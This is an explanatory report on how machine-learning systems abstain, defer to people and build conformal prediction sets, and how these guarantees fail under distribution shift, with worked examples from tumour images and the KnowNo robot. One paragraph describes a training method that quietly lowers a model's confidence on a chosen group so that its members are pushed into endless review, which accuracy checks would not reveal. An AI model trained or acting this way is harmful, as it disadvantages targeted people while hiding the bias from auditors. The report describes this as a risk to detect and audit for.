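# Abstention, Deferral and Conformal Prediction in Unfamiliar Conditions

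## How a machine can decline to answer, and what is guaranteed when it does

In machine learning, abstention means withholding an answer on a particular case. Most prediction systems lack this option. They return a label, a number or an action for any image, patient record or sentence they are given, however little it resembles their training data. A system with this option can refuse the case, pass it to a person or another system that is likely to do better (deferral), or return several candidate answers instead of one (a prediction set).

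In the 1950s, engineers working on machines that read printed characters analyzed what is lost when a machine declines to answer. The simplest form of conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets with a mathematical guarantee, dates from 2002. Typical uses are medical diagnosis, credit scoring and the screening of job applicants, because a wrong answer there can do far more harm than a late one.

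Someone still has to handle each case a system refuses, so a system that refuses nearly everything saves almost no work. A harder problem is that most of the guarantees assume new cases resemble the ones used to set up the system, while the cases where help matters most are often ones nobody foresaw.

### Selective classifiers

A selective classifier consists of a classifier, which maps every input to an answer, and a selection function, which maps every input to 1 (give the answer) or 0 (refuse). In the usual construction, described in Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (2025), the system answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. The score is commonly the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any possible answer.

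The answer rate is the share of cases a system answers, and the selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases, answers 800 and gets 16 of them wrong. Its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. If its classifier would have erred on 60 of the 200 refused cases, answering every case would have produced 76 errors, a rate of 7.6%. Neither measure means much alone, since a system can bring its selective risk close to zero by answering only the easiest case in a thousand.

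Designers therefore either cap the selective risk and maximise the answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and minimise the selective risk. To answer 80% of cases, for instance, a designer ranks the cases of a calibration set (labelled cases kept out of training) by confidence and sets the threshold at the 20th percentile. Training cases are poorly suited to this because a classifier's confidence tends to be too high on examples it has already fitted. The threshold can be expected to give an 80% answer rate on new cases only to the extent that they resemble the calibration cases.

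"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. In papers on selective classification, it is the share of cases the classifier answers. A classifier with 90% coverage answers nine cases in ten and may get any share of them wrong. In papers on conformal prediction, it is the probability that a prediction set contains the true answer. A conformal predictor returns a set for every case, and at 90% coverage about nine sets in ten contain the true answer. From here on, this report uses "coverage" only in the second sense.

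### Chow's rule

If the designer can assign a numerical penalty to each outcome, simple arithmetic gives the threshold for answering. Suppose that a wrong answer has a penalty of 10, a referral to a person has a penalty of 1 and a right answer has none. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − p). This is lower than the penalty for referring when 10 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means when p is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the two penalties are equal, and by convention the system answers. Because the total penalty is a sum over cases, choosing the option with the lower average penalty on each case also gives the lowest expected total.

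In general, the threshold is (E − R) / (E − C), where E is the loss from an error, R the loss from a referral and C the loss from a correct answer. With E still at 10 and C at 0, the threshold is 0.99 when R is 0.1 and 0.7 when R is 3. If there are only two possible answers, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should never refer when R is above 5.

Chow (1957) developed the rule for reading bank cheques while working at the Burroughs Corporation. The machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink as electrical signals, but worn printing and noise in the device could distort a signal until it fitted more than one numeral. Chow assigned weights to misreading, rejecting and reading correctly, and derived the machine that minimises the expected total weight. It computes a score for each possible character and one for rejection, then chooses the option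 with the best score. His more general version allows different weights for different mistakes, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

Chow returned to the rule in a 1970 paper, reprinted with the first in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The rule uses a single number t, the penalty for a referral as a fraction of the penalty for an error, with no penalty for right answers. The system answers if the probability of its best answer is at least 1 − t. Each case it answers then has at most a probability t of being wrong, so its selective risk cannot exceed t.

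The threshold t is also the fraction of additional refusals that remove an error. At t = 0.1, cases at the threshold have a 10% chance of error, so refusing 100 more of them removes about 10 errors and discards about 90 correct answers. Lowering t means discarding more correct answers for each error removed. Chow noted from practical experience that the last few errors take the most refusals to remove.

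Chow's own illustration gives a sense of the sizes involved. A machine takes one measurement and must choose between two equally common classes. In each class the measurements follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two curves have different means. The best rule refuses every measurement within a certain distance of the midpoint between the means. Putting t = 0.1 into his formulas gives these values:

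| Distance between the class means, in standard deviations | Error rate with no refusals | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 47.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 79.1% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 93.2% | 0.6% |

The costs are the same in every row, but when the measurement separates the classes poorly, the lowest-cost policy sends nineteen cases in twenty to a person.

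All of this requires that p be the true probability. Real systems work with estimates, and Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise were hard to get. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper on pattern recognition, points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can correct for estimates that run too high on one class and too low on another, but they cannot do much about estimates that are wrong on a kind of input that never appeared when the designer chose the thresholds.

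Chow's rule also assigns the same cost to every referral, whoever receives the case. Deferral instead bases the cost on an estimate of how well a particular recipient will do on that case. Suppose again that an error costs 10, the machine's best answer has probability 0.85, and a specialist's time costs 0.5. If the specialist is right on 95% of such cases, deferring costs 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.0 and answering costs 1.5, so the system should defer. If the specialist is right on only 80% of them, deferring costs 2.5 and the machine should answer, although a flat threshold of 0.9 would have referred the case. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that experts are hard to model because they are already trained, may be inconsistent, have limited time, and cost something even when right. Learning-to-defer methods estimate an expert's strengths from a sample of past answers, as in systems that pass some breast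 scans to a radiologist.

### Two reasons to refuse

A case can warrant refusal for different reasons. Ambiguity rejection is refusing an input that fits more than one answer. For example, a smudged numeral might be a 3 or an 8, even to a model trained on thousands of both, and on smudges too. Novelty rejection is refusing an input unlike the training data. A model trained on adults may have no sound basis for any answer about a child, even if the child's record looks perfectly clear. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a health-care system that uses a separate outlier detector to block predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

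*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity to two causes. The available measurements may not determine the answer, as when a smudge hides part of the input, or the chosen type of model may be too simple to express the true relationship, as when a straight line has to separate classes whose border is curved. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty can come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the model, or gradual change in the world. More data would help in these cases, if it were available.

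A threshold on the model's own confidence works well for ambiguous inputs. The smudge gets a probability of about 0.5 for 3 and 0.45 for 8, both below the threshold of 0.9, so the system declines to answer. The threshold is less reliable for novel inputs, because the probabilities compare the known classes only with one another. A classifier for the ten digits that receives a letter must still divide a total probability of 1 among the digits, and it can assign most of it to one digit.

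Chow's two bell curves give an exact example of the failure. If the class means are two standard deviations apart, a measurement ten standard deviations from their midpoint lies nine beyond the nearer mean, where neither class is at all likely to produce measurements. The formula still gives the nearer class a probability of about 0.999999998, because the farther class is far less likely to have produced the measurement. The machine therefore answers, with more confidence than it has on a typical member of either class. Chow's proofs don't cover the extreme case of an input that no known class could produce, because both papers begin by excluding such inputs.

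Hendrickx and colleagues argue that a rejector that reads the predictor's output can catch ambiguous inputs, while one that works separately from the predictor and compares each input with the training data usually serves only to catch novel ones. They reason from the information each design uses and do not measure how often confidence fails on new inputs. Many novel inputs may well land near a boundary between classes, where a confidence threshold will refuse them, but nothing in the threshold's design ensures that they land there.

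A novelty detector also makes errors. It accepts the smudged numeral, which is ambiguous but resembles familiar inputs, and it may flag an odd-looking 7 that could not be any other digit. Some recent methods combine the tests for novelty and doubt in one score, and the designer must decide how much weight to give each.

### Prediction sets by conformal prediction

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. Conformal prediction is designed to give a guarantee that holds even if the model is bad. The user chooses an error level, written α, such as 10%, and for each new case the method returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, it works as follows.

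1. Fit the model on the training cases, and keep the 99 calibration cases out of it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a case and a candidate answer fit badly with what the model has learned. For a classifier, 1 minus the probability that the model gives the candidate will do. Compute the score of each calibration case with its true answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
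4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and keep each one whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A clear numeral with 0.97 on 3 yields the set {3}. The smudge, with 0.50 on 3 and 0.45 on 8, yields {3, 8}. A designer can have the machine send every case whose set has more than one member to a person. If the model spread its probability evenly over ten digits, each would get 0.10 and the set would be empty, which is also a fair reason to send the case to a person.

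The n + 1 in the third step accounts for the new case. With only eight calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the set must contain every possible answer to keep the guarantee. A narrower set requires at least nine calibration cases at this target.

The same method works for predicting numbers. The score can be the distance between the forecast and the actual value, and if the 90th smallest distance is 2.3, every new forecast gets an interval extending 2.3 on either side. That interval has the same width everywhere, even if the quantity is much harder to predict in some conditions than in others. Dividing each distance by an estimate of the local noise widens the interval where the noise is large. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because the guarantee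 holds for any score but a poor one yields sets too large to be useful.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this, but the method doesn't require independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since the first card changes the odds for the second.

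Adding the new case, with its true answer, to the 99 calibration cases gives 100 scores. The model was trained on separate data, so the scoring function treats all 100 cases alike, and the scores are exchangeable because the cases are. Assuming for now that no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest).

If the new score is among the 90 smallest of the hundred, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it. The threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, then lies above it, and the set includes the true answer. If the new score ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, including the threshold, and the set excludes the true answer. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the set includes the true answer with a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

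The argument does not depend on how good the model is. It holds even for a model that guesses at random, although that model's prediction sets will be enormous. It also does not require a large sample or a particular shape of distribution.

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over everything that could vary, including the draw of the calibration cases. One unlucky batch of 99 calibration cases can give a threshold that is too low for all later use. When the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the long-run coverage from a single batch follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A developer who calibrates once may well deploy a system with 86% or 94% coverage. Using more calibration cases narrows the spread.

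The guarantee also does not apply separately to the answers the machine gives without help. Suppose that 30% of prediction sets contain a single answer, and that the machine acts on those and refers the rest. The sets miss the correct answer in up to 10% of all cases, and every miss could fall among the single answers. A third of the machine's unassisted answers would then be wrong, even though coverage was still 90%. Coverage gives no useful upper limit on selective risk in this example, so a developer who needs a limit has to measure the risk directly on labelled cases or choose a method designed to control it.

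### How an unforeseen case escapes

A conformal guarantee may not protect an unforeseen case even when it comes from the same population as the calibration data, because the case may be of a rare kind. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients are under 70, and its diagnostic model has learned mostly from them. The clinic calibrates the model for 90% coverage, and the resulting prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 94% of the younger patients and 54% of the older ones. Average coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though nearly half of the older patients get a set without the right diagnosis. Ordinary calibration targets only the average, and no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

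The guarantee can also fail when the population changes. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a system was set up and those in which it works. The proof assumes that a new case's score is equally likely to take any of the hundred places, and this no longer holds if the case comes from a different population. Its score may tend to rank high, and then the true answer falls outside the set more than one time in ten.

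An important special case is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chances of each answer for a given input stay the same. Suppose the clinic takes over a neighbouring practice, so that half its patients are now over 70, but a given record still implies the same chances of each diagnosis. If the clinic keeps the old threshold and coverage within each age group is unchanged, average coverage falls to 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 54% = 74%. A new strain of disease that gave familiar symptoms a different cause would be a different kind of shift, because the same symptoms would now imply different diagnoses.

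So the same older patient was a rare member of the population before the takeover and is a typical member of the changed population after it. The right description depends on how cases reach the system, and for a single strange case it may be impossible to tell which one applies.

If the model's probabilities were exactly right for every record, each case answered under Chow's rule would still have at most a probability t of error after the clinic's growth. The ceiling on selective risk would then hold for any mix of ages, though the answer rate might fall, since harder cases are now more common. In practice the model has learned from few older patients, and its probabilities are probably least accurate for them. Conformal prediction tolerates inaccurate probabilities but needs an unchanged population. A new kind of patient can invalidate both guarantees by changing the population and making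 the model's probabilities less accurate.

Statisticians can recover part of the guarantee while conditions drift by reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mix or by moving the threshold as errors come in, but they have to notice the change first. Although the clinic can see from its registration records that its patients have become older, the 99 calibration scores have not changed, and the clinic cannot detect the fall from 90% to 74% until true diagnoses come back for the new patients.

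## Tumour images from a hospital the model has not seen

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which models classify by whether they show cancer. In the version researchers use to test models under changed conditions, the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Staining and scanning vary between hospitals, so the same kind of tumour can look different on their slides. A selective classifier suits this work because a pathologist can read the images it does not classify, but the designer has to set its threshold on images from the hospitals in the training data.

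### Certifying a maximum error rate

Conformal coverage puts no useful limit on the errors among a machine's unassisted answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that does. The user picks a maximum selective risk (the error rate among those answers), such as 1%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, such as 0.001. The procedure also needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and a calibration set, here of 5,000 images.

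1. Sort the images by confidence and try a threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the n images that the classifier would answer at this threshold and the e errors among them.
3. Find the highest true error rate that is still plausible after so few errors. This is the rate b at which n answers would contain e errors or fewer with a probability of only δ/13.
4. If b is below 1%, lower the threshold so that the classifier answers more images. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the remaining part of the list each time.

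Searching 5,000 images by halving takes at most thirteen rounds, so we divide δ by 13, and the chance that any of the thirteen bounds fails stays below δ. Each bound b solves Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/13, where j runs from 0 to e. If the classifier answers 4,000 images and gets 15 wrong (0.375%), b is about 0.9% and the threshold passes. With 20 errors, b is about 1.1% and the threshold fails.

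The proof holds for any confidence score. A poor score only makes the classifier abstain on more images, whereas Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on standard photo collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, their network erred on about 6.5% of images when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of about 5,000 fresh images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred classes, it answered only 21% of images even with a 2% target, so a person would have to label the other 79%.

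The measured error rates stayed below the certified bounds in all the tests, but the bounds look too tight for the claimed 99.9% certainty. In the 1% case, the published rates imply about 31 errors in 3,900 answers on the labelled sample. For those counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the published figure is 0.99%.

Only the third step requires new cases to resemble old ones. Its formula treats every answered image as an independent draw with the same chance of error, and the result applies to later images only if they come from the same population. The other steps work the same way on any data, so nothing in the procedure shows when this assumption fails. Suppose images above the threshold had an error rate of 0.4% at the old hospitals, but the new hospital's stain produces equally high confidence with an error rate of 6%. The classifier would still answer those images under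 a certificate for a 1% error rate.

The certificate also gives every kind of error the same weight. If 20 of 1,000 answered images contain a tumour and the classifier calls all 1,000 normal, its selective risk is 2%, although it has missed every tumour. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of missed cases and false alarms to later work.

### The ideal accuracy curve

The better a classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the fewer images it must refuse to meet an accuracy target. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare classifiers with an ideal that answers all the cases it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all cases, the ideal is 100% accurate at any answer rate up to *a*, and above that its accuracy is *a* divided by the answer rate. For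 a classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 images right, the ideal makes no errors on its first 900 answers, and at 950 answers its accuracy is 900/950, or 94.7%.

The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real accuracy at the same answer rate. It is averaged over all answer rates, so 0.03 means that the real accuracy is, on average, 3 percentage points below the ideal.

Even the best possible rule can fall short of this ideal. In Chow's illustration with two bell curves, it still made errors on the cases it answered, where the ideal would have made none, entirely because the classes overlap. Rabanser and Papernot call this overlap "noise". They argue that the sum of five terms limits the size of the gap. The terms are noise, a model too simple for the task, confidence that ranks wrong answers above right ones, chance variation in a finite test sample, and a remainder that covers imperfect training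 and distribution shift.

Their experiments vary some of these sources one at a time. To test noise, they gave Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test. The average gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions with the least noise and 0.316 on the quarter with the most. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, reports the average gap on CIFAR-100 for three model sizes. It was 0.086 for a small network, 0.033 for a medium one and 0.031 for a large one.

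These experiments are better evidence than the inequality. As written, the term for an overly simple model compares the probability that the classifier's answer is right with the probability that the true label is 1. For a clear negative, those probabilities are 1 and 0 when the classifier is correct, so the term takes its largest value even though there is no mistake. The sum of the terms can therefore be far larger than the real gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms also affect one another.

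### When the images change

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap under three kinds of shift. The simplest uses "two moons", an artificial task in which a model must separate two interlocking crescents of points. They slanted the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them sideways, without changing the correct labels. The second uses CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. The third comes from Camelyon17 and is the only one that arose outside a laboratory.

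In Rabanser's thesis, the average gap between a classifier's accuracy and the ideal for choosing which inputs to answer was 0.116 on two moons after the sideways move. On CIFAR-10C the gap grew from 0.004 for clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. On Camelyon17 it was already 0.081 on validation images that matched the training conditions. Rabanser and Papernot report that as shifts grew stronger, accuracy fell farther below the ideal and confident answers were more often wrong.

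Part of that growth would occur even if the ranking were no worse, because a bad ranking does more harm when there are more errors. A classifier with accuracy a and random confidence scores has an average gap of a × ln(1/a), which is 0.049 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%. The rise from 0.004 to 0.106 therefore reflects both lower accuracy and any change in the ranking, and the average gap cannot separate the two.

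The ranking of confidence scores also depends on the summary measure. Traub et al. (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed averaging the risk that an error goes undetected. When they compared 13 confidence scores on 6 datasets, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on 5 of the datasets.

### Rescaling confidence and reordering cases

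A natural response to overconfidence is to correct the model's probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a single constant before the conversion, and the developer chooses the constant on held-out data. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

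Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant, makes its confidences better calibrated but hardly changes how they rank the images. Suppose three images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and rescaling turns these into 0.93, 0.84 and 0.77. A classifier that may answer two of the three answers the same two as before, with the same errors. With only two classes, as in Camelyon17, the order cannot change. With three or more it can, because the constant affects an image with one strong rival answer differently from an image with two weak ones. Rabanser and Papernot show that two images swap places only when their scores nearly coincide.

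The thesis's CIFAR-100 results show both effects. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Network | Confidence score | Average gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Highest class probability | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| Small | The same, after temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Small | Average of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| Large | Highest class probability | 0.031 | 0.066 |
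| Large | The same, after temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Large | Average of five networks | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap unchanged. It is still useful to a designer who sets the threshold by Chow's rule. Better calibration puts that threshold nearer the right place on the curve, but it does not change the curve.

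Averaging several networks does change the order. Suppose one network gives its answer a confidence of 0.95 on each of two images. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, agree with it on the first image at 0.95. On the second, two agree and two prefer the other answer, also at 0.95. The average confidence in the first network's answer stays at 0.95 for the first image but drops to 0.59 for the second, which moves much later in the queue. This requires training and running five networks.

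Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, avoid most of that computation by training one network and saving copies of it during training. An image gets a low score if the answer keeps changing from one saved copy to the next. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. However, the gains in the table were measured on test images that match the training data, and five networks trained on images from the same hospitals may all make the same mistake on a new stain.

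### Error gaps between groups

A higher threshold can raise average accuracy but lower it for some patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading cue tends to accompany the right answer. One contains 156,848 chest X-rays, used to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on tubes and miss patients with fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most, because some of them have had no diagnosis or treatment. In the other datasets, the cues are gender (for hair colour in portraits), the background (for types of bird), mentions of Christianity (for toxic comments) and negation words (for whether one sentence follows from another).

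Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by answer and cue. They trained ordinary models, which never saw the groups, and then raised the confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy at the start, the results varied:

- On the portraits, accuracy fell as the model refused more.
- On the X-rays, birds and comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
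- On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% once the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

To judge whether refusals favoured some groups, the study compared the classifiers with a baseline that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but picks them at random, regardless of group. The classifiers did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst-performing group.

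The cause is the distribution of confidence within each group. Each case's confidence can be written as a positive number if the answer is right and a negative number if it is wrong. Suppose these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for a majority group and at −0.5 for a minority that makes up a tenth of cases. With no refusals, the classifier is right on 84% of the majority and 31% of the minority. If it refuses every case with a confidence below 1, it is right on 96% of the majority cases it answers and 18% of the minority ones. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the minority's decline. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves, and a wider family of symmetric curves, refusals raise a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lower it if it starts below.

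To make the groups more equal before adding refusals, they trained models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, a method known as group distributionally robust optimisation. Refusing more cases then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, about as fast as in the random comparison, though it still fell slightly short on the birds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels during training. A developer can label the hospitals in the training set, but a hospital that has supplied no images cannot be one of the groups.

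Later work showed that someone could create such a disparity on purpose. Rabanser's thesis describes a training method that lowers a model's confidence on a chosen part of the population while keeping its answers correct. A lender could use it to send unwelcome applicants into endless review as "uncertain" cases, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this. Checking its calibration would, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies, but the auditor needs test cases from the affected group. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap separately for sensitive groups and documenting what happens to refused cases.

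### Remedies at a new hospital

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* notes that most earlier methods do not account for a shift. One way to account for it is to make the selection score depend on how unfamiliar a case is. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses an answer. A distance-based score measures how far those features are from the average of each class, relative to the spread of the class, or from those of the nearest training images.

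Chow's two bell curves show why distance works best in combination with the model's own output. A measurement nine standard deviations from the nearer mean gets a probability of almost 1, and its distance exposes the problem. A measurement at the midpoint is only one standard deviation from either mean, so a rule based on distance alone would accept it, although the answer there is no better than a coin toss. The two can be combined by subtracting a tenth of the distance to the nearer mean, in standard deviations, from the probability of the best answer. The far measurement then scores about 0.1, the midpoint 0.4 and a measurement at one of the means 0.88. With a threshold of 0.6, the model refuses the first two and answers the third.

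The weight of one tenth is the weak point, because the labelled images from the old hospitals include few distant cases and so are a poor guide to how much distance should count. A developer with several hospitals can leave each out in turn and choose the weight that works best on the missing one. Even then, an unfamiliar stain may push every slide from the new site past the threshold, including those the model would have read correctly, and the pathologist would have to read them all. Rabanser and Papernot's shift experiments used the highest class probability as the confidence score, so they do not settle how much a distance score would help on Camelyon17.

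Rabanser and Papernot list other remedies from earlier research but do not compare them on the new hospital's images. A hospital can run a statistical test for differences between its images and the training images, reweight the old labelled cases to resemble the new ones, or adjust the network using new images. Several of these need no diagnoses for the new images, so a hospital could apply them before using the classifier on its first case.

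Labelling images from the new hospital restores the certificate more directly. If the hospital fixes one threshold in advance and the classifier makes no errors on n answered images, Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying a maximum error rate of 1% (b = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 299 answered images with no errors, or 473 with one. If the classifier answers half of the images it receives, a pathologist has to label about 600 images in the first case and 950 in the second.

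## Robots that ask for help when several actions look plausible

Household robots often get incomplete instructions. If a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which bowl the person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text) proposes several actions, and a threshold removes the implausible ones. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who only has to pick from a short list.

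### One instruction from start to finish

One test scene is an office kitchen with a closed top drawer and a closed middle drawer. A Coke, a bottle of unsweetened tea and a Pepsi are on the counter. A person asks the robot to put the Coke in the drawer, without saying which one.

1. A program writes out the scene and the instruction as text.
2. The language model reads this text, together with a few worked examples from other scenes, and writes four possible next steps. Here they are picking up the Coke, putting it in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer, and picking up the Pepsi.
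3. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
4. The model has to answer with one letter, and the program records the probability it gives to each. Suppose these are 0.48 for the top drawer, 0.40 for the bottom drawer, 0.05 for picking up the Coke, 0.04 for the unlisted option and 0.03 for the Pepsi.
5. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, both drawers remain and the robot asks which one the person wants. If the top drawer had received 0.85, it would have been the only option left, and the robot would have used it without asking.

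The model answers with a letter because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer sentences get lower scores even when they describe the same action. Ren and colleagues also tried scoring whole sentences in a simulated task with an 85% target. Compared with scoring letters, this raised the share of scenes in which the robot asked for help from 18% to 32% when the instruction described an object loosely, and from 79% to 100% when it was vague about a number.

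The threshold comes from 400 calibration scenes in which a person has marked the right option. Labelling them took about an hour and a half, or four hours for tasks with several steps. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability of the right option's letter. An unlucky batch of scenes can lower coverage for all later use, so Ren and colleagues calibrate for more than the target to be 99% sure that coverage will reach the target with the batch they have. By their formula, an 85% target requires calibrating for about 89%, which makes the threshold the 357th smallest of the 400 scores instead of the 341st.

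If the set contains the right action, the robot either performs it or offers it to the person, who picks it. The robot therefore fails only when the set leaves out the right action, so 85% coverage gives a success rate of at least 85%. This assumes that the person answers correctly and that the arm does what the plan requires.

### Success rates and requests for help

In simulation, a robot arm rearranged blocks and bowls on a table, following instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. Ren and colleagues set a target of 85% and ran 200 trials for each method and each kind of vagueness. They compared KnowNo with five alternatives:

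- Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level.
- Ensemble Set does the same, but takes its probabilities from 20 differently worded prompts.
- Prompt Set asks the model to list the plausible options itself.
- Binary asks the model whether it is certain.
- No Help always takes the most probable option.

KnowNo's success rate was closest to the target overall. At some success rates it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set, and the reduction was largest on the vaguest instructions. Ensemble Set did well at some settings, but it took 20 times the computation and sometimes gave the right answer a probability of zero.

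Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set and No Help in tests on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food by a person's likes and dislikes after learning only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot worked in the office kitchen. They adjusted Simple Set until it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo, so that they could compare how much help each method used.

| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
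|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot carried out its actions successfully about 86% of the time. For every 100 tasks, the robot asked 67 questions and avoided 25 wrong plans, or nearly three questions for each wrong plan avoided. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in a typical household might need to ask fewer questions.

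KnowNo asks for help more often when it uses a worse language model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E regardless of the options. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still chose correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of the kitchen scenes, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. A better model might reduce the number of questions, but the robot would still need to ask when the instruction doesn't make clear which drawer the person means.

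These results confirm the theory under its own assumptions, since Ren and colleagues drew the calibration and test scenes from the same lists of objects and instructions. The researchers suggest that a robot could collect calibration cases in its owner's home, which would help with ordinary requests there.

### From one step to a whole task

A robot that gets each step right 85% of the time, independently, completes a five-step task only 44% of the time. One remedy is to require 97% coverage at each step, which keeps the total chance of a miss to at most 15%, but the robot then usually asks for more help than necessary. Multi-step tasks also violate the assumptions of ordinary calibration, because each action changes the scenes that follow.

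KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks rather than single steps. For each calibration task, the program finds the lowest probability that the model gave to the right action at any step. If those probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, the task's value is 0.3. The program sets the threshold from these values in the usual way. With a threshold of 0.2, this task's prediction sets contain the right action at every step, but a task with a value of 0.1 has at least one step where the set misses it. So if 85% of new tasks have a value above the threshold, every set contains the right action in 85% of tasks.

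The calibration tasks assume that all earlier steps went correctly, so a robot that has made a mistake may face scenes unlike any in those tasks. The proof still works because the first mistake can happen only when a prediction set misses the right action, and that task already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

Some steps have more than one acceptable action. If either a Coke or a Sprite will do, the calibration uses whichever one the model assigns the higher probability. In a task with several steps, the guarantee holds only if the person also chooses the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, which few people would know to do.

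### What an 85% target leaves open

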